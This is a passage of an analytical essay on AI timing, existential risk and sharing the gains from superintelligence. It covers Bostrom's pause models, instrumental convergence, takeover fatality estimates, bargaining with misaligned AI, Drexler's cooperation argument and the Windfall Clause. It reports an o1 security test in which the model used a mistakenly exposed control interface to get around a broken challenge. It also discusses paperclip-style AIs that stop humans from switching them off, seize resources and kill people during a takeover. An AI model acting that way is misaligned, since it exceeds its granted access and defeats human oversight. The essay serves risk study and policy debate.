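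This conflicts with Amodei's plan, which slows progress before models reach critical capability, although the two men reason similarly. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current models can teach them a lot. If he is right, the period of fast safety progress has already begun, and Bostrom's own model would give more reason to slow down now. Saving the whole delay until after AGI is also risky, because AGI's owner would have to hold back the most valuable technology in the world while rivals catch up or try to steal it.

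Better evidence can matter as much as extra time. Bostrom models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, with a launch date that depends on the results. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by about two years but slightly raise the risk. Amodei's first proposal, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, could supply this kind of evidence, but it helps only if a bad result can stop a launch.

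### Whose lifetime sets the schedule

People alive today would not agree on a launch date, because someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy child almost certainly would. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about seventy, because the young then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age, and suggests that long lives seem less appealing than they should because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

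A more serious problem is that the model counts only years of life and their quality. People also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and they may dread everyone dying at once much more than dying in old age. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since people love their parents as well as their children. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. The model also omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

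The length of the pause can also depend on whether AI is the only route to longer lives. If medicine cut death rates to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy before the launch, the 1.3-year pause would grow to about five years for someone who discounts the future by 1.5% a year, but would stay at 1.3 years for someone who discounts it by 3%. Funding research on ageing would therefore reduce what the people with most reason to hurry lose by waiting. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

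### A delay that never ends

If the cosmic endowment is out of reach without advanced AI, permanently giving up the technology would forfeit most of the value at stake, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Bostrom also responds to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds it, from age and disease.

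The worry is practical because a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. Suppose a pause raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, and a permanent ban would lose everything. The pause is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 1.2%. If the pause instead raised the chance of survival to 90%, the limit would be about 11%. A pause with an end date, or with clear conditions for lifting it, is therefore worth more on this view than an open-ended one of the same expected length.

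According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would make the ban on superintelligent AI permanent from the start, but a later Congress could repeal it. According to Bostrom, even the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

A ban might also leave other ways to reach the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted that the necessary AI could take millennia to develop. If a society without superintelligence needed an extra 10,000 years to start settling space, it would lose about a hundred-thousandth of the endowment. The ban would be a catastrophe for the long-term future only if it also blocked the slower ways of settling space, or left people exposed to other dangers that killed them before they could do so.

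### If other civilisations would use the galaxies

Starlight that humanity never uses is wasted only if nobody else uses it. Bostrom limited his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will have settled it by the time we arrive.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three co-authors estimated how close such neighbours might be. Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. They explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilisations expand fast and stop new ones from arising in the space they take, so a species like ours can only appear before they arrive. In their model, these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The physicist S. Jay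 Olson had built cosmological models of such expanding civilisations some years earlier. Nobody has seen one, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Neighbouring civilizations lower the value of our survival, because they would use some of the resources we left unused. If they would use 90% of our share, and use it as well as we would, extinction would destroy only a tenth as much value, and the break-even delay for one percentage point of safety would fall from ten million years to one million. This reduction would not apply if their use of the resources were worthless or cruel, or if an AI killed us and then took the galaxies itself.

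Aliens also give us a reason to hurry, since whoever sets out first gets more space. But although they can change how much is at stake by a large factor, a short delay would lose us only a tiny fraction of it. If two civilisations expand at the same speed and would meet in 200 million years, a one-year delay on our side reduces our volume by less than one part in a hundred million. Slowing AI development by two years would still be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by about two chances in a hundred million.

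Bostrom's 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* is about how to behave towards such neighbours. The "cosmic host" is whatever powerful beings set the rules at the largest scale, which might be alien superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom argues that these beings may have norms, and that we have moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that would respect those norms. He considers it arrogant to insist that human preferences prevail everywhere, and recommends humility because humanity would be a weak newcomer.

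A superintelligence that sets out to grab everything could wrong or provoke other civilisations, which is some reason to take time over an AI's character. There is less reason to delay in order to learn those civilisations' norms, since a few more years on Earth are unlikely to reveal what they want. There may be no host, or several with incompatible rules, and a host's power would not make its rules just. An AI that deferred to its own guesses about the host's wishes could also use them to override the people it was meant to serve. A more modest aim would be an AI that can cooperate with others if it meets them and does not treat every unclaimed resource as its own.

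## An AI with the wrong goal that takes all the resources

In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts by running a factory, then acquires more metal, more energy and better machines so that it can make more paperclips. If people switched it off, there would be fewer paperclips, so it stops them. After using up Earth, it moves on to the asteroids, the Sun and eventually every galaxy its probes can reach. People die because they are in the way or because the AI has another use for the energy and materials that keep them alive, not because it hates them.

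Bostrom made famous the example of an AI that is told to make paperclips for a factory and takes all the resources to do it, which illustrates that a system can be very good at pursuing a worthless goal. Yudkowsky considers the factory a distortion of the idea. In his version, nobody asks for paperclips. Training leaves the AI with a goal that no human chose, and the most efficient way to satisfy it happens to be making tiny molecules shaped something like paperclips. Better instructions might prevent the factory disaster, but they wouldn't help with a goal that arose by accident.

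### Why so many goals call for more resources

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI agents with almost any goal would develop the same "basic drives", such as acquiring resources, because these increase an agent's influence and freedom of action. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, according to *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* gives the example of an AI that would probably seek a huge amount of computing power to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

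*Instrumental convergence* suggests that a behaviour serves "almost any goal" if at least 90% of possible utility functions (numerical scorings of outcomes) seem to favour plans that include it. But training doesn't pick goals at random. If 90% of possible goals lead to resource-grabbing, developers might still reliably produce AIs with goals from the other 10%, or they might almost never do so.

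Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a theorem about a toy universe. The universe consists of separate regions. In each one the agent can act or leave things alone. Actions can use up resources or yield them, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on another. It judges an outcome by adding up a score for each region:

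U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Suppose people live in one of these regions and the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so the region's score never changes. Stripping the region uses 2 units of resources and yields 10. If the agent could use the extra 8 units to raise its score elsewhere, leaving the region alone cannot be the best plan, because stripping it would give a higher total score.

This result may not hold if the agent cares about the region, if taking the resources costs more than they yield, or if extra resources would not improve the outcome anywhere else. The last condition never applies to a paperclip maximiser, because it can always make another paperclip, but it could quickly apply to an AI with satiable goals. For a weak AI facing well-armed humans, the costs might exceed the gains. The sum also leaves out goals, such as a wish for variety, that make the value of one region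 depend on what is in the others.

The theorem is therefore valid but narrow. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much we can learn from this result and several later ones about the risk from real AI. An agent can find some extra power useful without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. The toy model also assumes an agent that plans across its whole universe, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone will build one.

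Real AI systems already acquire access they were not given when it helps with a task. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a bug kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky expects more of this behavior as companies train AI on harder problems, because models that give up easily are worse at solving them.

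The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei cited in his call for slower progress, was more serious because it reached outside computer systems. Both cases are evidence that an AI will gain unauthorised access as a means to an end. The paperclip scenario requires an AI whose goal would still call for more energy after the task was over, and neither case shows this.

### Would it leave Earth a little sunlight?

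Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI building a Dyson swarm could leave a gap for our sunlight and lose almost no energy. Some people conclude from this that even an indifferent superintelligence would leave us alone.

Yudkowsky replies with an analogy. The businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. He won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He would need a reason to want you to have it. In the same way, an AI that cares nothing for humans would do slightly better by taking all the sunlight, and the size of the solar system doesn't change that.

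Commenters on the essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the analogy. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has, and people grant such requests more readily than requests for cash. Another commenter answered that humans would be one claimant among many, since every earlier generation of AI might have as good a case for a planet of its own. Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds, because an AI doesn't have a reason to spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. But the point settles little, because even a very weak reason would be enough when so few resources are at stake.

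Trade would give a superintelligence a reason to leave us our sunlight only if it gained more from trading with us than from using the sunlight itself. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of work and the less productive one five. But the example assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't compare the value of a country's labour with the value of its land. When cars replaced horses, owners sent many horses to slaughter because the horses' work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

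Lost sunlight is also a misleading measure of what an AI that plans to settle other galaxies would give up by sparing humanity. It would have hundreds of billions of billions of stars to use, so the light lost through a small gap around one of them would hardly matter. It would lose more from delay. Fast industrial growth on Earth could wreck the climate, and avoiding that might slow the AI down. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something like a month. At Ord's rate of loss, a month's delay would put one galaxy in 60 billion out of reach. Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would use up between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources in total.

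Soares also expects the AI to kill us because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might be a dangerous rival. Killing everyone could be easier than watching everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each human using only slightly more resources than it takes to feed that person. His answer works for an AI that has already won, but one still fighting for control might not have guards to spare.

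### How much concern would be enough

The dispute is now about whether an AI would care about humans even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honouring gods they don't themselves believe in. Humans are the only known example of a highly intelligent species, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. He sees no good argument that AI would be a million times less kind. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave kindly, at least on the surface.

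Soares doubts that a slightly kind AI would be kind in the way we need. An AI with a slight interest in human-like beings might replace us with beings that suit its tastes better. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He thinks making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in the right way, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If he is right, the fact that sparing us would take few resources helps only after most of the alignment problem is solved.

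In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on the disagreement. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He gives an 85% chance that they would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70% chance that the AIs would have this motivation and that it would be enough.

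An AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them in several ways. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. AIs in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down together. An AI might never get round to a very minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Even if slight concern stops an AI from killing people as a by-product of industry, it may not stop the AI from killing them during a violent takeover, when doing so could help it win.

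Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One commenter on the post put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, mostly from the hope that they would keep humans in order to trade with aliens who value them. These are personal guesses, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds. Greenblatt and the commenter differ far more about whether an AI would care at all than about how much it would have to give up to act on that concern.

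### Comfortable and permanently powerless

A 2025 version of the slight-concern argument led to a further prediction, that humanity would probably live well but never regain control. On this view, a superintelligence that had decided to let people live could provide medicine and good institutions with almost no effort, because it would already have worked out how. It would have to ration only matter and energy, so it would give humanity a pleasant life within a small, fixed share of the universe. One advocate estimated a 20% chance of human extinction and a 2% chance that humanity would get a significant part of the cosmic endowment, and assigned most of the remaining probability to this middle outcome.

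Humans treat weaker animals terribly in factory farms, which seems to count against this prediction. The reply is that farm animals suffer because they are useful, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies, and so no reason to make our lives worse to profit from them. This reply only addresses exploitation. An AI with peculiar ideas about what is good for us could still make our lives worse.

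Someone with linear values would lose nearly everything in this outcome. Someone with satiable values might get all they wanted, but only as long as the AI remained willing to provide it, and they would have no way to compel it.

The AI may also be unwilling to spend the resources needed to keep people physically alive, although 8 billion human bodies need only about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could keep everyone alive in shelters while the oceans boiled outside, or scan their brains and run the scans on computers, which might take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts a scan as death if the person did not agree to it and would object on reflection.

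### Whether an unaligned AI's future would be worthless

The argument so far has treated every galaxy the AI takes as a loss, which is right if the AI makes paperclips. But an AI might instead build a civilisation with art, friendship and happy inhabitants, and someone who values these things wherever they occur should not count that future as worthless. In the terms used earlier, the AI would reach as many resources as humans could, and the dispute is about how much value each unit of resources would produce.

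In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if people should be happy to hand it the world even though it is unaligned. He argues that the question of which AIs would qualify is neglected and time-sensitive. He also warns against extending sympathy to every AI that seems to deserve it, because developers can train a system to appear sympathetic whatever its goals are.

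One of his arguments is that if many civilisations develop AI, all of them might do better by handing their futures to minds that would have been equally generous in their place than by insisting on their own values. This argument favours AIs that would be generous in this way, so it gives little comfort about an AI whose goals arose by accident.

Soares expects the accidental kind to produce almost nothing of value. He is open to strange futures, and hopes people will one day befriend aliens and build new kinds of minds. But he thinks evolved aliens would share more with us than an AI would, because they too would have had to raise young and live in groups. He also suspects that consciousness was an accident of our evolutionary history. He gives a 90% probability that fewer than 1% of hundreds of independently built superintelligent AIs would be conscious, though he admits this may be too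 extreme.

Soares argues that something can steer the world without conscious experience. He imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until it gets the result it was built for. Such a machine would be immensely powerful without thinking at all, which proves the point in principle. The example is weaker evidence about real AI, which learns from human language and solves problems by something that at least resembles reasoning.

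How much value an unaligned AI's future would have affects priorities even among people who agree that takeover would be a disaster. If, for example, it were worth a quarter as much as a good human future, preventing a takeover would save only three-quarters as much value as preventing a pandemic that killed everyone and left the galaxies empty. This would make alignment research somewhat less important to someone with linear values, but would make no difference to someone who mainly wants living people to survive.

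### Offering the AI a share

If the AI has goals of its own, people could try to give it a peaceful way to pursue them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a game-theoretic case for giving AI systems economic rights. They argue that humans and misaligned AGIs would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this, with the human payoff first.

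| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think a right not to be harmed would do little on its own, because it creates no trade. If years of trade raised the peaceful payoff from 3 to 5 for both sides, neither could gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need to trust that the other preferred to trade.

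They expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than most people assume. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might have too few chips to spare any for running repair robots. It could instead ask humans to look after its servers, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine that it could design easily and they would value enormously. But the AI could also build more chips and robots, and copying a skilled AI worker costs almost nothing, so human labour might soon be worth less than the resources that humans live on. The AI would also have more to gain from attacking. In a payoff table, an AI that could win easily and then use the whole solar system might value victory at 1,000 and peace at 5. Salib accepts that there are no guarantees, and that humans may be doomed if covering Earth in solar panels is by far the AI's cheapest source of power.

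*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, contains a different kind of deal. In its "race" ending, misaligned AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States aligns its own superintelligence, but China's is misaligned and less capable. The United States gives the Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

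That deal is plausible because the weaker AI would probably lose a fight and a stronger AI can hold it to its promises. The terms can be made more precise. Let p be the AI's chance of winning if it fights, s the share of resources on offer, and q the chance, in the AI's view, that humans will pay. An AI with linear goals that would get nothing if it lost should accept if

q × s > p

If an AI with linear goals has a 5% chance of winning a fight and a 50% chance that humans would honor a deal, it should hold out for more than 10% of the endowment. Humans with purely linear values should refuse, because a fight would lose them only 5% on average. A bargain is possible if the fight would destroy a lot, or if people would give up many galaxies to avoid a 5% chance of being killed. An AI with satiable goals might accept a single galaxy, as long as humans were more likely to honor the deal than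 it was to win.

The more an AI trusts humans to keep a deal, the less they need to offer it. If it believed there was a 90% chance that they would keep the deal, it would accept anything above about 5.6% instead of 10%. This is a practical reason to make credible commitments to AI systems early, through enforceable contracts and a record of kept promises. Such commitments are most useful while humans can still win, because an AI strong enough to take everything doesn't need a deal.

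### What each side would do now

Each of the three exceptions to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem suggests a different kind of work today. Alignment research aims to make an AI care about the region where people live. Securing computer systems and offering an AI deals can make seizing resources a worse option for it than leaving them alone. Developers can also try to give an AI goals that more resources would not help it achieve.

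It is hard to limit an AI's goals. An AI told to make exactly 100 paperclips could use a planet's worth of computers to check that it had counted correctly. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work, because that could take the least effort. He also expects companies to replace any easygoing AI with a more profitable one. But a company has no obvious use for an AI that wants the whole Sun, and would rather have one that works hard on a cancer drug and then stops. Researchers can test whether existing systems both work hard and stop when they are done, although good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that it will last in a superintelligence.

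Yudkowsky concludes that governments should sign a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. A chapter of his book with Soares depicts an AI that boils the oceans to cool its machines and takes stars apart for fuel. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the chapter is partly meant to convey how much is at stake, and that its main claim doesn't depend on how close technology gets to the physical limits.

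Christiano and Greenblatt also want to avoid a takeover, and neither thinks the argument about sunlight should change anyone's plans much. Christiano considers a risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. But he thinks people are more likely to die in a conflict between AIs than to be killed by one indifferent AI for their atoms. When rivals are fighting, a lead of a few days can decide who gets the galaxies, so an AI that spent a month protecting Earth could lose them. His reasoning therefore suggests more emphasis on preventing a race between powerful AIs, which would save lives even if humans had already lost control.

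Shulman is more concerned with what campaigners tell the public. Most people care much more about whether their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies. If extinction is far from certain, telling them that everyone will die misleads them, even if the speaker thinks losing the galaxies would be just as bad.

People who expect comfortable disempowerment have the most to gain from a long pause. A thousand-year pause would lose about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies, while handing them to an AI could lose nearly all. The usual objection is that something else might destroy humanity first. Supporters of a pause answer that most such dangers are man-made, and that a world able to stop AI development for that long could control those too. This answer is only partly convincing, because a treaty that monitors a few huge data centres might do nothing about a virus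 made in a small laboratory.

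## A thousandfold expansion shared by rivals: Drexler's argument for cooperation

Even if every AI does what its owners want, the owners may fight one another over what the AIs produce. Two governments that expect AI to transform industry could each try to take nearly all of the gains. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler argued that this would be a mistake if the gains were large enough. Rivals who expect a thousandfold increase in resources can expect any reasonable share to make them enormously richer, so getting a good share should matter much more to them than getting the largest one.

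He calls this "Paretotopian goal alignment". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" more loosely, for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He wants policies that the American military, China's Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off.

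The rivals in this argument are people and their institutions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls his rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his view. If he is wrong about this, people will have to bargain with AI systems as well as with one another.

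### What a thousandfold expansion could contain

An expansion of this size would not require leaving Earth, because capturing a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the planet would multiply energy use by a thousand. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman calculates that 5–10% of that sunlight, divided equally among everyone alive, would give each person about a million watts.

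A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If computers and robots became as efficient as biology, a million watts could power 50,000 AI workers, each with the computing power of a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Either would use the full million watts, so one person who wanted both could have, for example, 25,000 AI workers and 5,000 robots.

Shulman values the 50,000 AI workers at more than $50 billion a year. An AI that worked every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn $876,000, which puts the total nearer $44 billion. Wages would collapse in a world with 400 trillion such workers, so nobody would have that income, and the figure is better read as a measure of how much work would get done.

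### When taking more would pay

Drexler compares the thousandfold expansion with growth of 50%. Suppose one of two equal rivals takes 90% of the enlarged total. The other is left with less than a third of what it started with after 50% growth, but 200 times as much after thousandfold growth. Drexler argues that an actor gains little by taking much more than a fair share of so large a total, and risks a conflict in which it could lose everything.

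He doesn't say how large the risk of failure would have to be. The following example is an added illustration, not his own calculation. Two rivals each hold half of all resources. They can split the enlarged total equally, or one can try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, that rival has only what it holds today. Let G be the factor by which resources grow and f the chance of failure. With logarithmic values, on which every doubling is worth the same, the seizure pays if

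(1 − f) × ln(1.8 × G) > ln(G)

because 90% of the total is 1.8 times an equal share. The table gives the risk of failure below which a seizure pays.

| How the rival values resources | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: twice as much is twice as good | 71% | 44% |
| Logarithmic: each doubling is worth the same | 59% | 8% |
| Satiable: value levels off | 47% | 0.04% |

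The last row sets value at 1 − 1/m, where m is the rival's resources as a multiple of what it has today.

With logarithmic values, the thousandfold expansion turns a reasonable gamble into one that needs a 92% chance of success. The gain from a successful seizure is ln(1.8), or about 0.59, at every scale. But the amount at risk grows, because a failed seizure forfeits an expansion worth 0.41 in the first case and 6.9 in the second.

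Drexler concedes the point about the gain in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A logarithmic formula gives equal value to a rise in yearly resources from $100,000 to $200,000 and a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people who now receive $100,000 would be far more eager for the first, because they judge both from their current position. The satiable row fits this attitude, since in it the second rise is worth a thousandth as much as the first. If governments also think this way, almost any risk of failure outweighs the potential gain. But people's attitudes to their own spending are weak evidence of how a government values power.

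The result also depends on what the loser keeps. Suppose a failed seizure leaves the attacker with a tenth of the enlarged total. If the attacker values resources logarithmically, seizure is the better choice when the risk of failure is below 27%, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. The size of the expansion therefore matters only if a conflict could prevent the loser from sharing in it. A nuclear war could do that, but a dispute over mining rights might not.

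The threshold also depends on the number of rivals. With ten equal rivals and logarithmic values, it rises from 8% to 24% in the thousandfold case, because 90% of the total is now nine times a fair share. But defeating nine rivals is also harder than defeating one.

### Why the victim might give in

The same reasoning can persuade a victim to surrender. After 50% growth, a rival that accepts a tenth of the total ends up poorer than it began, so it has strong reason to resist. After thousandfold growth, accepting a tenth makes it 200 times richer. Suppose that resistance would either restore the equal split or leave the victim with only what it holds today. A victim that values resources logarithmically should then resist only if it is at least 77% sure of success. An aggressor who expects this reasoning will consider a seizure fairly safe.

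Drexler's best reply is that people are more likely to support outcomes they see as reasonably fair. People do often reject an insulting offer even when refusing leaves them worse off. The side offered only a tenth may also doubt that it could keep that share, since whoever holds the other 90% might later try to take it.

### Linear values, status and power

A rival with linear values would attempt the seizure if its risk of failure were below 44%, and an even larger expansion would hardly change that threshold. Cooperation with such a rival needs another basis, such as moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own moral values.

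Drexler thinks that abundance would soften competition for status. Billionaires could stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy someone who wants to stay ahead of those below, but not two rivals who both want to be first. If a failed seizure left both sides with what they hold today, a government that cared only about its share compared with its rival's would lose nothing by trying, so it would try however unlikely it was to succeed.

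In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann suggests another way to look at unequal shares. Alice starts with 2 units of resources and Bob with 1, and both double every year. Alice always has twice as much, but Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This is reassuring if Bob cares about his standard of living, but less so if he fears Alice, whose lead grows from 1 unit to 1,024 in ten years. The reachable universe is also finite, so the doubling must eventually stop, and after that Bob never catches up.

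Drexler admits that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. That is plausible for most people, but the leaders of governments and large companies, who would make this decision, have often spent decades seeking power over others.

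### Fear of attack

Even a rival that wants only a fair share may strike first because it fears betrayal. In the thousandfold example, suppose it believes that agreeing to share leaves a 20% chance that the other side will seize the whole expansion. If striking first would remove that danger, attempting a seizure is the better choice whenever the risk of failure is below 26%, up from 8% when there is no fear of betrayal. Weapons that one side buys for protection can create this fear in the other, a problem known as the security dilemma.

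Drexler argues that rivals should build systems that can defend but not attack, and let each other check what they have built. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes "structured transparency", which controls exactly what information inspectors receive. Redaction, limits on queries, and AI that searches for suspicious patterns could reveal a bioweapon or a rogue AI without exposing everything else. A commenter on Ammann's essay, paraphrasing Drexler, notes that defensive and offensive build-ups have usually been hard to tell apart, but that better verification could change this.

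The case for cooperation depends heavily on this answer, and Drexler has not shown that it would work. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* claims that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security, but defers a full discussion. Ammann guesses that defence is easier than attack, but considers this an empirical question. With so much unclaimed matter in the universe, a powerful actor might gain more by expanding elsewhere than by fighting over Earth. However, a rival left in peace could also expand and return stronger, which gives a fearful government a reason to attack early.

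### If the gains arrive in stages

According to the footnote, the argument also holds only if rivals make something close to a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. With logarithmic values, a rival that looked only one doubling ahead would attempt a seizure at any risk of failure below 46%, and it would face this temptation ten times. A more patient rival would count the later doublings as potential losses. Drexler's argument therefore holds only if governments either expect very fast growth or plan far ahead.

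Some forecasters expect the expansion to be very fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI agents could develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. The article calls for harder thought about what building a Dyson sphere would take. If the necessary mines and factories take decades, governments may face choices much like those they make today about ordinary growth.

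The gains may also reach one rival first. 80,000 Hours suggests that a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months, and warns that countries that hold back could be overpowered by rivals whose economies have grown a thousandfold. If economies doubled every four months, a country that started a year late would have an economy one-eighth the size of the leader's. The leader might then put its risk of failure below 8%, in which case even logarithmic values would favour a seizure. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest before anyone has a clear lead, whether on Earth or in space.

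### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Drexler wants people to explain the prospect of abundance and draft agreements before governments need them. In 2018 he said there was no overlap between the technologies officials found credible and those that physics makes realistic. He therefore suggested discussing tamer versions. Very cheap solar power could stand in for the Sun's whole output, and widespread automation for superintelligence.

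Experts from rival countries could draft agreements through "track two" diplomacy, informal talks that commit no government. When events discredited existing policies, leaders would have an alternative ready. Drexler expects that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd. A December 2024 article listed in Drexler's *AI Prospects* urges governments to rethink national strategies and prepare to change course.

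These preparations require little money, but publicity could backfire because it would also show governments how much they could gain by winning. A government with satiable values would have more reason to cooperate, but one with linear values may start racing sooner.

Bostrom and colleagues add a reason to make agreements early. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most actors would benefit from a deal that works like insurance. Suppose two equal rivals are in a race where the winner would take the whole thousandfold expansion and the loser would keep only what it has now. A rival with logarithmic values should refuse to share equally only if it is more than 91% sure of winning. With linear values, it should refuse if its chance of winning is above 50%. The deal becomes harder to make as one side pulls ahead.

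Bostrom and colleagues also appeal to fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the danger from superintelligence. They argue that she should therefore receive some of the benefits if it goes well, and they make "universal benefit" one of their policy aims.

Another aim is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It means satisfying a wide range of modest goals, such as a decent income for everyone, once doing so takes only a tiny fraction of total resources. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. After thousandfold growth, less than 0.4% would be enough.

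In a world this rich, whether the powerful give anything matters much more than whether they give 1% or 10%. A guaranteed minimum is therefore a better target for early negotiations than an exact division of the whole, at least for people with satiable values.

Bostrom and colleagues also want continuity, so that wealth and power do not become more concentrated than necessary. Yet they say it might be worth favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, in case only that actor could prevent a global catastrophe. Such an actor would have little need to bargain with anyone. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle how to choose between these aims, and they leave policy design to later research.

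### The Windfall Clause

A company can promise a share of its future profits before it knows whether it will have any. According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom first proposed the idea in *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed it into a contract under which AI companies would donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The payments would rise in brackets, like an income tax:

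| Yearly profits as a share of world output | Portion of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe $1 billion. The paper's own example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Divided among everyone alive today, that is about $60 each, far below the basic income that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

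The clause would redistribute far more in an extreme case. If a company's profits somehow reached 90% of world output, the company would give away about 42% of world output and keep 48%, close to the equal split in Drexler's example.

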